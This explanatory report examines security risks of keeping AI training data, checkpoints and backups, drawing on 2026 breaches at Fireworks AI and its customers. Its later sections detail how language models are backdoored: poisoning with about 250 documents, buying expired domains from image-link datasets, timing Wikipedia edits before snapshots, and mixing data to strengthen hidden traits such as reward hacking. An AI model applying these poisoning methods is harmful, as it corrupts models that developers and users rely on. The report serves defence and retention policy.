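# Security risks of keeping AI training data, checkpoints and backups longer than needed

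## What do AI developers keep after training, and why can keeping it be a security risk?

In AI development, retention means keeping data or a model in storage after the task that required it has ended. Developers keep the training corpus, which is the data a model learns from, and the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Turning the corpus into finished weights also produces many working files, and developers tend to keep a lot of these too. They need some of these files, and the law requires them to keep others. Over-retention means keeping data or a model longer than any stated purpose or legal duty requires.

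An intruder can steal a stored copy, use a stored model to find out what data it was trained on, or alter a file that the developer will later reuse. Over-retention is a different problem from weak security. A badly guarded store is a risk as soon as it holds any files. Keeping files longer than needed adds to the risk by leaving more targets in place for more time.

### What each stage leaves behind

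Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published all the data, code and intermediate models from its development. Theft isn't a concern for these files because anyone may download them, but a company with a closed model produces the same kinds of files and wants to keep most of them secret.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), selected from a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text. The pool and the mix are separate datasets that share many documents, and the pool was itself made by cleaning raw web pages and PDFs. Later training stages had their own pools, one of 2 trillion tokens and one of 640 billion.

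Some datasets contain only links to content. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit software-security foundation, gives the example of LAION-400M, a collection of image addresses. A developer that keeps such a list and downloads from it again years later gets whatever is at those addresses by then.

After the main training run, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on sample answers that people have written or ranked. Meta did this in six rounds for Llama 3 and gathered new human preference rankings in each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If an outside firm does the labelling, it may have copies of the prompts and answers on its own systems, and these remain even after the developer clears its own disks. In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, Sherman (2025) urges developers to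 check the security of every supplier and warns policymakers against focusing on one kind of data, such as weights, and neglecting the rest.

Fine-tuning also creates more models. The Olmo 3 release lists fourteen named models, twelve of them derived from two base models. For one fine-tuning step on the larger model, the team trained four versions in parallel at different learning rates before comparing and merging versions. Each version is a complete set of weights, including those that did worse in the comparison.

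Developers keep evaluation sets, the questions and answers used to test a model, so that they can give the next model the same test. More data accumulates once a model is in service. Sherman mentions questions and face images that people upload, as well as performance data in system logs. Some developers train on the data they collect in service, so a user log can become part of a training corpus.

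Retiring a model ends the service but does not by itself delete anything. Any of the items described so far may also have backups, which are second copies for restoring lost or damaged data. Nobody can change or delete an immutable backup for a set period, which protects it from attackers but also stops the developer from deleting anything in it early. If the backup is encrypted, the developer may still be able to make the data unreadable by destroying every copy of the key, which is called cryptographic erasure.

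### Why checkpoints pile up

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point during or after training. It often includes the optimizer state, the extra numbers needed to resume training where it stopped. Teams save checkpoints often because large runs are often interrupted, and each time they lose any work done since the last checkpoint. Thousands of processors have to work in sync, so one faulty part can stop them all. During 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

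Saving too often also wastes time. A standard formula for the best interval between saves is T = √(2 × δ × M), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 55-day run on 504 processors that trained a model with 102 billion parameters (learned numbers). A save took about 18 seconds and a failure came about every 56 hours, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The team saved every 2.23 hours for most of the run, which was too seldom by the formula.

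Even so, the run wrote 523 checkpoints of about 1,295 gigabytes (GB) each. Use of the shared storage rose from about 450 to 963 terabytes over the same weeks, which Lablup attributes mainly to accumulating checkpoint files. The increase equals nearly 400 checkpoints, about three-quarters of the total, which suggests the team deleted relatively few during training.

Other runs saved more often. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports a 48-minute interval for the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, which its developers calculated with a similar formula. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes an older system that saved every five minutes. These intervals don't show how long teams keep checkpoints, because a team can overwrite one as soon as it has a newer one. In *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training*, Lockwood (2025) surveyed more than 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs, an average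 of over 2,000 per run, for the storage vendor VAST Data. He infers from the traffic that teams save frequently to drives inside the training machines and copy to shared storage at a slower, fixed pace. He counted what arrived on the shared storage but gives no figure for how much of it the customers still had a year later. Lablup's storage curve is better evidence of retention, though it covers one project and stops at 55 days.

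Crash recovery needs only the latest good checkpoint or two, but older ones have other uses. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) mentions going back to an earlier state when training suddenly gets worse, studying how a model changed as it learned, and merging several saved states into one. Meta averaged checkpoints from the end of training to produce the final Llama 3 base model. Staff who keep a few dozen checkpoints until a training stage ends usually have a good reason.

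### How large a checkpoint is

The size of a saved model file depends on the number of parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, the file takes up 140 GB and is enough to run the model.

Resuming training takes more. With Adam, a very common optimizer, the run also needs a more precise 32-bit copy of each weight and two running averages per weight, also at 32 bits. Together these add 12 bytes per parameter:

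- 16-bit weights: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- optimizer state, with the 32-bit copy counted in: 70 billion × 12 bytes = 840 GB
- full checkpoint: 70 billion × 14 bytes = 980 GB

Lockwood uses the same 14 bytes and puts the uncertainty at around 15% either way. The total varies partly because different software saves different data. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains that Olmo's training code saves the 32-bit weights and the optimizer numbers, then rebuilds the 16-bit weights when it needs them. That brings the total closer to 12 bytes. Published sizes are close to the rule. The sizes from the benchmarking group MLCommons are for a storage test built to resemble real training, and the other two come from actual runs.

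| Parameters | Full checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 95 GB | 13.6 | Maurya and colleagues |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 13.0 | MLCommons |
| 102 billion | 1,295 GB | 12.7 | Lablup |
| 1 trillion | 15,000 GB | 15.0 | MLCommons |

Some teams save the two kinds of file separately. The run in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) wrote a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and about 225 GB of 16-bit weights for serving and evaluation. The team kept the checkpoint on a drive inside the training machine and accepted that it would be lost if the machine was replaced. Serving and evaluation need only the weights, so the weights probably have more copies in more places. They are also easier to steal because they are smaller and fit on a cheap portable drive.

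### Loss of secrecy and loss of integrity

Model theft means obtaining a model's weights, or a working copy of them, without permission. A thief who has the weights can use them to learn about the training data, though an intruder who steals the corpus itself can read that data directly. Training data extraction recovers pieces of the corpus from a model, such as a passage that the model reproduces word for word. Membership inference reveals only whether a given record was in the corpus, but if the corpus came from the patients of one clinic, that may be enough to show that someone was a patient there.

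All of these are losses of secrecy. The developer still has its files, unchanged, and may never notice the loss. It also cannot undo the loss, because deleting the original does not delete the thief's copy. Deleting a record from the corpus also does not change the models that have already learned from it. The developer would need to apply unlearning to those models, which means changing or retraining a model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data.

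Loss of integrity means someone has changed a file the developer relies on. Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase in a prompt. OWASP notes that ordinary tests tend to miss backdoors, because testers mostly try normal inputs and nobody can spot a backdoor by reading the weights. An intruder can also edit the weights directly, which is one form of what the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls model poisoning.

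Tampering with a stored file does no harm until someone uses the file again, and the developer can reverse it if a clean copy survives. A developer can identify the clean copy using a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, provided it took the hash before the tampering and stored it elsewhere. A provenance record usually includes hashes and also lists where data or a model came from and what was done to it. Each extra copy is one more file that can be stolen, but it may also help the developer detect tampering.

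NIST classifies attacks on machine learning by whether they harm integrity, privacy or availability, and counts the theft of secrets about the model itself as a privacy attack. It leaves attacks on the platforms where AI systems run to ordinary cybersecurity. Copying a checkpoint from a poorly secured server is an ordinary break-in, so a large part of the retention problem falls outside NIST's classification. OWASP does cover it, with entries for leaks of training and test data, leaks of weights, and changes to either in storage. NIST uses "model extraction" to mean learning about a model, typically by sending it queries, not extracting its training data.

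### How exposure grows with copies and years

Let p be the chance that an intruder gets at one given copy within a year. The copy then has a chance of 1 − p of coming through the year untouched. If a developer keeps n copies for t years, and what happens to one copy has no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them come through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n × t times. The chance of at least one breach is the remainder:

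1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 1%, keeping three copies for one year gives a chance of about 3%, and keeping twenty copies for five years gives about 63%. If the developer instead deletes all but three of the twenty copies after the first year, the exponent falls from 100 copy-years to 32, and the five-year chance falls to about 27%. Better security can reduce the chance as much or more. If p is 0.1%, keeping all twenty copies for five years gives a chance of under 10%.

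The 1% is an invented number, used only for illustration, and p can change from year to year. It may gradually rise on an old server that nobody updates. It should be lower in a restricted archive, meaning encrypted long-term storage that is cut off from daily use and whose keys are controlled separately. The formula also treats all breaches as equally serious, whether the thief gets a current model or a failed experiment.

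The weakest assumption is that the copies are secured independently. If they share administrators or credentials, one stolen password may open them all. In the extreme case, twenty copies are no more likely to be breached than one, and a 1% annual risk adds up to only about 5% over five years. But an intruder who succeeds gets everything at once, and 1% is likely to be too low for a store that so many people and machines can open. Real collections probably fall between full independence and this extreme, so the number of copies is a poor measure of exposure unless one also knows who can reach them.

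### What "longer than needed" means

Whether a developer has kept a file too long depends on what the file is for, as well as its age. A checkpoint from Lablup's run was needed for crash recovery only until the next one was safely in storage, about two hours later. If the team planned to merge it with other checkpoints, it was useful until the end of that training stage. For a later investigation of the model's behaviour, it might matter for years. Developers therefore have to state a purpose that can end, because a file kept since it "might be useful" could be kept indefinitely.

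Security can itself be a reason to keep data. When a team distorts its training data to reduce the effect of possible poisoning, OWASP recommends keeping the original data so that the team can try different amounts of distortion. That reason lasts at least until the trials are over.

Developers without a stated purpose for keeping files usually keep everything, partly because of cost. Ettinger and colleagues price the computing time for their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million. A full checkpoint of it, at 14 bytes per parameter, takes up about 450 GB, which would cost $9 to store at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month. An engineer deciding whether to delete it weighs that monthly $9 against the small chance of having to repeat expensive work. At the same price, the 510 terabytes that built up in Lablup's run would cost about $10,000 a month, but nobody makes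 a decision about the total. That cluster's storage was still only 43% full at the end, so a lack of space didn't force anyone to decide what to delete.

Unclear ownership also makes files hard to delete safely. Someone has to know that no colleague depends on a file, and the person who started the run may have moved to another project or left. Security guidance can also overlook these files. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists secure storage under all four stages of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation), but lists decommissioning under only design and operation. A checkpoint from an abandoned experiment never reaches operation, so if nobody planned its deletion during design, no later step covers it.

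## What have breaches shown about stored training data and models?

Breaches have shown that attackers can reach stored AI data. In 2026, intruders got into internal datasets at the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Intruders also got into customers' datasets and model weights at Fireworks AI that year. These cases are weaker evidence about the risks of keeping data too long, because intruders can take files in daily use along with files that should have been deleted years ago.

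A breach is evidence of over-retention only if the company no longer had any stated purpose or legal duty to keep some of the files when they were stolen. Outsiders can't judge this without knowing how old the files were and what they were for, which companies rarely publish. The software company Blackbaud is an unusually clear case because US regulators alleged after its 2020 breach that it had kept former customers' data for years longer than it needed. Regulators can demand internal records, but for most AI breaches the public has only what companies and reporters publish.

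### The two intrusions at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs openly released AI models for more than 10,000 business customers and trains models on data that customers supply. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events of October 2026 from the companies' statements. On October 6, Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read environment variables (settings that a program loads when it runs) from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. Customers had stored access keys for other services in those settings. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

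The second intrusion began on October 23, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorized program on them. Fireworks detected this the same day, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

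Fireworks' account of the first intrusion changed over the following month. The company said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models, datasets or training data. On November 9, with outside investigators involved, it reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, stored keys, datasets and incomplete model weights.

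"Incomplete" could mean that the weights came from an unfinished training run, in which case they were checkpoints that someone could run. It could also mean that the intruder got only part of a file, which may be useless. An unfinished run may have been still in progress, or the customer may have abandoned it months earlier. Outsiders can't tell from Fireworks' published description which of these happened, so they can't tell whether earlier deletion would have removed the weights.

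The intruder may have wanted the customers' keys rather than the datasets. Fireworks linked the October 6 intrusion to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a business in which those keys are valuable. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security firm Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for AI developers that had disclosed incidents in October and early November. In the public reports, attackers repeatedly targeted environment variables, though Wiz had too little evidence to blame a single group. An old dataset with no resale value can still be stolen if it is stored within reach of something attackers can sell.

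Fireworks' live services offer the closest comparison in this case between stored and unstored data. They store no prompts or answers by default, and 杨 reports that the company found no evidence of leaks from them. This makes sense because a thief cannot copy a record that was never stored. However, it is weak evidence, because Fireworks had at first found no evidence of access to datasets either. This setting also cannot cover all data, since a training dataset must be stored during the training run.

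### What Uber, Notion and Cursor lost

Three Fireworks customers have described their own losses. David notes that none of the public statements confirm a single intrusion behind all three.

Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks that held drivers' personal data. On October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, someone used Fireworks' credentials to read names, addresses, dates of birth and driver's licence numbers there. Uber's alerts for unauthorized access didn't go off because the credentials were the supplier's own. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* cites TechCrunch's count of 149,346 people notified, which comes from a filing with the Oregon attorney general. In *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers' license information in data breach*, Whittaker had earlier found figures for only three states, which add up to 7,870.

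Fireworks told Uber about the breach on October 9, and Uber immediately cut its data connections with the company, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*. The connections were therefore still open, but that doesn't mean Fireworks still needed all the records. A service that checks new licences would need recent ones, while a finished training project would need none. Neither Whittaker nor Cybernews reports what the data was for or how old it was, so the size of the loss, though large, doesn't show how much data was kept longer than needed.

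A hack of Fireworks AI exposed transcripts of users' chats with the AI assistant in Notion, an app for notes and shared documents. Notion had used Fireworks to classify chats for Insights, a feature that shows business customers how they use AI. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that the intruders accessed transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be matched to a user or workspace. The transcripts still contained whatever people had typed, which could include passwords.

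Fireworks alerted Notion to the breach on November 2, and Notion at first believed that the intruders had reached only synthetic test data. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that on November 3 Notion disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its files there. On November 6 Fireworks warned that the leak might include real customer records, and by November 8 Notion had a confirmed list of what the intruders had taken.

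Notion deleted its files at Fireworks ten days after the second intrusion, when copies had already been taken. Deleting them before the theft might have prevented the loss, but that depends on when the classification jobs had finished, and the reported timeline doesn't include those dates. Fireworks had no obvious need for the transcripts after returning a job's results, though Notion might have wanted them to check errors or repeat the job. The timeline does suggest that Notion didn't have a reliable list of what it had stored at Fireworks. Without such a list, a company can't delete files on time even if it has a rule for doing so.

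Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most useful evidence on the age of stolen material. Its *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. The attacker used the key to copy coding-agent traces (logs of what an AI coding assistant did in a session) from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The traces were mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train models on them.

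The traces were old logs from fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode, but a few contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker got into Cursor staff's online tools with these credentials, then into archived source code, some customer support data and more credentials. On October 29, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a tampered copy of a popular coding extension in the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. The copy stayed up for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it.

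Whether the traces were kept longer than needed depends on what counts as a purpose. Cursor says the storage was for "historical offline analysis", which has no natural end. If the attacker copied the traces in October, as the Fireworks timeline suggests, those from 2025 were at least nine months old. Deleting traces after six months would have removed all the 2025 traces by the end of June 2026, and they made up most of what the attacker took.

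Deleting traces after six months might not have stopped the rest of the attack. Cursor doesn't say whether the working credentials were in the 2025 traces or in newer ones that would have been kept. Removing credentials from every trace, or replacing them before anyone could use them, would have stopped the rest of the attack regardless of the files' age. Earlier deletion would clearly have reduced the amount stolen, but it was one of several measures that could have limited the later damage.

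The three companies also responded differently. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Notion deleted all its data in the Fireworks system. Uber cut its connections. Cursor switched off the key it had issued and ended Fireworks' access to every dataset the two had shared. Cutting access prevents further copying by the same route, but the data stays in storage, and someone still has to decide how long to keep it.

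### Mercor and the risk of a shared supplier

Mercor hires specialists to write and grade training material for AI developers. In March 2026 attackers reached it through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to send requests to different AI models. Someone had uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, these versions appeared to contain code that searched a machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then encrypted and sent them out. Such credentials can give attackers access to a company's stored files even if none of those files are on the infected machine.

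The attackers claimed to have taken four terabytes of data from Mercor. Mercor confirmed a security incident connected with LiteLLM, but it did not confirm that figure. The attackers had a reason to exaggerate, since a larger theft makes their threat stronger.

A supplier like Mercor may store prompts, model answers and grading instructions from several competing labs, and these can reveal what each lab is trying to teach its next model. A thief may be able to get all of this material by breaking into the one supplier, instead of having to break into a separate store for each lab. A lab that wants its old material deleted needs a contract that requires the supplier to delete it and someone to check that the supplier has done so.

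Data-labelling suppliers such as Mercor could plausibly keep data longer than needed, because their work comes in projects that end. But they may also have to keep finished work for a while to settle pay disputes or correct errors. The public evidence from Mercor shows the danger of concentrating data in one place, but without an inventory that matches the stolen files to project dates, outsiders can't tell how much of the loss earlier deletion would have prevented.

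### Microsoft's 38 terabytes

An older case had more to do with how long access lasted. In September 2023 Wiz published *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Microsoft's researchers had put a link in a public code repository so that others could download image-recognition models. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that grants permission to whoever has it. The token should have covered only the models, but it covered the whole storage account.

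The researchers published the token in July 2020 with an expiry date in October 2021, which they then extended to October 2051. Wiz reported the problem in June 2023 and Microsoft revoked the token two days later, so the storage account had been open for almost three years. The 38 terabytes are the amount that anyone with the link could have reached, not an amount known to have been stolen.

The account also contained backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft described the two as former employees, so over-retention is more likely here than in most of the other cases. A company may need a leaver's files for a handover or a legal dispute, but an account used for sharing public models is an unusual place to keep them. Without knowing when the two left, outsiders can't tell how long the backups had been out of use. Deleting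 the backups would have prevented the messages and passwords from being exposed.

The token also allowed its holder to change and delete files, and the models were in a format that can run hidden code when a user opens a file. An attacker could have replaced a model with an infected copy, and people who trusted Microsoft's repository would have downloaded it. Deleting the backups would not have removed this danger, because the models had to stay where they were for public use. A short-lived, read-only token limited to the model files would have prevented both the tampering risk and the exposure of the backups.

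### Keys that stay valid too long

The compromise of LiteLLM itself also involved long-lived credentials. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* describe how the project believes attackers were able to publish the malicious versions in March. Its automated build process ran the security scanner Trivy without fixing which version to use, and it picked up a compromised one. The scanner had access to the long-lived credentials used to release new versions of LiteLLM. Within days, the project had deleted or replaced all the keys it considered affected.

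Another LiteLLM attack followed in October 2026, and it began with an exposed key that nobody had revoked. The mistake was similar to over-retention, though not strictly a case of it, because a key is neither training data nor a model. It is also much easier to judge from outside. A leaked key is no longer needed once a replacement works, so outsiders can tell it should have been revoked without knowing the age or purpose of any dataset. For the same reason, the attack is evidence for revoking keys quickly but has little bearing on how long to keep a training corpus.

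Infobae reports on two companies whose stolen keys Wiz tracked. In both cases someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft, but heavy use began only days later. One key was used for between 14 and 120 requests a day until the fourth day, when it was used for about 800,000 over 30 hours. The other was used for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, a week after the theft. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000. Either company could have avoided most of its bill by revoking the key within three days of the theft.

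## How can old training data poison a new model?

Old data can carry poison into a new model in four ways:

- An intruder alters a corpus while it is in storage.
- A developer keeps a list of web addresses, and an attacker takes over some of them before the next download.
- Poison enters the data at collection, nobody notices, and the developer uses the same data for later models.
- A publisher withdraws a dataset, but copies keep circulating.

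Recent experiments suggest that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model, so all of these could matter even if an attacker controls only a small share of the corpus.

### How few documents are enough

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each model got roughly 20 tokens of clean text per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up a smaller share of the larger models' data.

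Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was harmless, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured its effect by perplexity, which is how hard a text is to predict. Text was already visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to create the backdoor.

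For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

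The 250 figure has not been shown to hold for every model and attack, because the experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and cover only simple behaviours. The team also didn't check whether a backdoor from the main training run survives later safety training. In a separate test, the team planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened it. That test was practical because the Pythia project had kept and published checkpoints from the middle of its training runs, including optimizer states.

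If the number does stay roughly constant, a larger archive is no safer, and the poison in it is harder to find. If 250 documents in an archive of five billion are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100,000 at random has about a 0.5% chance of seeing at least one. Software can scan every document, but someone has to specify what to look for. A filter for garbled text might catch the documents in this experiment, but a real attacker would probably write something less obvious.

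The longer a developer keeps a training corpus, the more time an intruder has to alter it, though age alone doesn't poison the data. An intruder with the kind of access that Microsoft's leaked token gave might need to change only a few hundred documents in a corpus to poison a model trained on it. Hashes taken at collection would reveal the change if the developer checked them before each training run. An intruder could also alter a new corpus between collection and training, but would have less time to do it. The public accounts of the Fireworks and Mercor breaches describe people copying data, not altering it.

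### Buying the addresses on an old list

LAION-400M and similar datasets list only image addresses and captions, so each user has to download the pictures. Domain names are leased, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are part of the list.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, priced this attack. For no more than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. They also worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy:

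| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older lists of web addresses are generally more exposed, but new ones can be at risk too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of it, because some domains had expired while its makers spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

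To get the download figures, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset and logged who requested the missing images. They returned only an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test whether altering a small number of images could matter, researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attempts to get a picture wrongly flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

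The researchers also searched two of the datasets for real attacks, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. The one match they found belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements. The attack was possible and cheap, but they found no sign that anyone had used it on these datasets.

Cryptographic hashes stop attackers from swapping the images in a dataset if the publisher takes the hashes when it first collects the images. The downloader hashes each image it receives and throws away any that don't match. An attacker can't make a different picture with the same hash. After researchers reported the problem, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool. Downloaders also have to run the check. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only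 one checked them.

A hash check also rejects images that have changed for harmless reasons. A website may resize its pictures or save them in a new format, and either change alters the hash. CC-3M had 3.3 million images in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A strict check would have thrown away the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would save more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that still passes.

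A developer that kept the images it downloaded in 2021 is safe from this attack, but one that kept only the list and downloaded the images again in 2026 is exposed. Keeping the images takes up storage and raises privacy and copyright problems, but keeping the list is more dangerous as far as this attack is concerned.

### Bad edits that stay in a Wikipedia snapshot

Many language models are trained on Wikipedia, usually on the full copies it publishes at regular intervals. Editors tend to undo vandalism within minutes, but if a copy is made before they do, the bad edit stays in that copy permanently.

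Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could time a malicious Wikipedia edit to land just before the article was copied. At the time of the study, the copying of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day, with several programs working through the articles in numerical order. Wikipedia published the start time, and the pace hardly changed from one copy to the next, so the researchers could use older copies to predict when the process would reach a given article, mostly to within about 30 minutes.

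About a third of bad edits lasted longer than an hour. Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. These estimates ignore account bans and edit limits, so a real attacker would probably reach fewer articles. But 6.5% of English Wikipedia is hundreds of thousands of articles, and the gibberish backdoor needed only 250 documents.

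A hash doesn't help here because the file already contains the bad edit when it is first hashed. The researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. They estimated that a one-day wait would catch about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

This attack works just as well on a copy made yesterday, so deleting old data doesn't prevent it. But switching to a newer copy limits how long a bad edit stays in use, because editors have usually removed it from the live page by the time the newer copy is made. A developer that reuses a 2022 copy in 2026 misses four years of corrections.

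### Training again on poison that nobody noticed

Any model trained on a stored corpus that contains poison can pick it up. The usual response would be to delete the known bad examples and retrain from scratch, which is expensive and may not solve the problem if other bad examples remain. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) tested cases where the developer had found only part of the poison. Full retraining removed about 41% of the poison's effect, because the undiscovered examples taught the new model the same trigger. A method that edited the trained model instead removed about 94%.

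Of the four routes, this one depends most directly on retention, since a developer can't reuse a corpus it no longer has. If the poison is still online, though, a developer that deletes the corpus and collects a new one from the same websites may pick it up again. Deleting the corpus would also destroy evidence that could help trace the poison to its source.

Screening data before storing it helps, but harmful data can still pass. Anthropic suggests that filtering may fail even in principle when one model trains on another's output, because subtle statistical patterns in that output can carry an unwanted trait even when none of the content looks suspicious.

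### Mixing old data with new

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding plenty of clean new data can strengthen the effect of flaws in old data instead of diluting it.

In one study's main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the answers that were pure lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. This copy never answered ordinary questions in German, even when they mentioned Michael.

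Next they mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the normal model had written for users with other names or no name. The fine-tuned model then answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean data led to German answers at most 4% of the time.

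The proposed explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so it is unclear which one the German goes with. Training tends to link the German to the number task, which doesn't appear in normal conversation, so the trait stays hidden. The clean lists contain the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the predictor of the trait.

They put this into a simple formula, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

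L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%. With the same clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, L is about 6%, so a small enough dose still fails. The formula doesn't explain why a very large dose sometimes worked without any clean data, and the researchers present it as a simplified hypothesis.

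They saw the same effect with a more worrying trait. They fine-tuned a model on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming the way a task is scored, under an instruction that asked for it. When all the examples were reward hacking, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were reward hacking and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, it stayed near 4.5%.

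The type of clean data matters a lot. Replacing the clean number lists with general instruction data brought the German answers down to 0%. In the reward-hacking experiment, the figure was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with school maths problems. Removing the names from all the number lists also stopped the German answers completely.

An old dataset often has some feature that newer data lacks, such as a supplier's template or an outdated system prompt. Suppose a developer combines customer-service answers from 2023, which all begin with the same header, with answers from 2026 that don't have it. If the old set was poisoned, the model could learn to produce the poisoned behavior only when it sees the header, because the new answers contain neither. Testing the old set by itself might not have revealed the problem, so it would be safer to test a model trained on the actual mixture.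 Researchers have suggested removing or standardizing such features before mixing, but they haven't tested this.

This is an extrapolation from small experiments. Apart from one digit classifier, the researchers used two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on poisoned data they had made themselves, and did no pretraining. They also cite earlier work in which clean data almost eliminated a trait. Clean old data doesn't become dangerous when a developer adds new data to it, and two new datasets from different suppliers could produce the same contrast. The results are a reason to distrust an old test that cleared only part of a corpus, but they offer little guidance on how long to keep the corpus.

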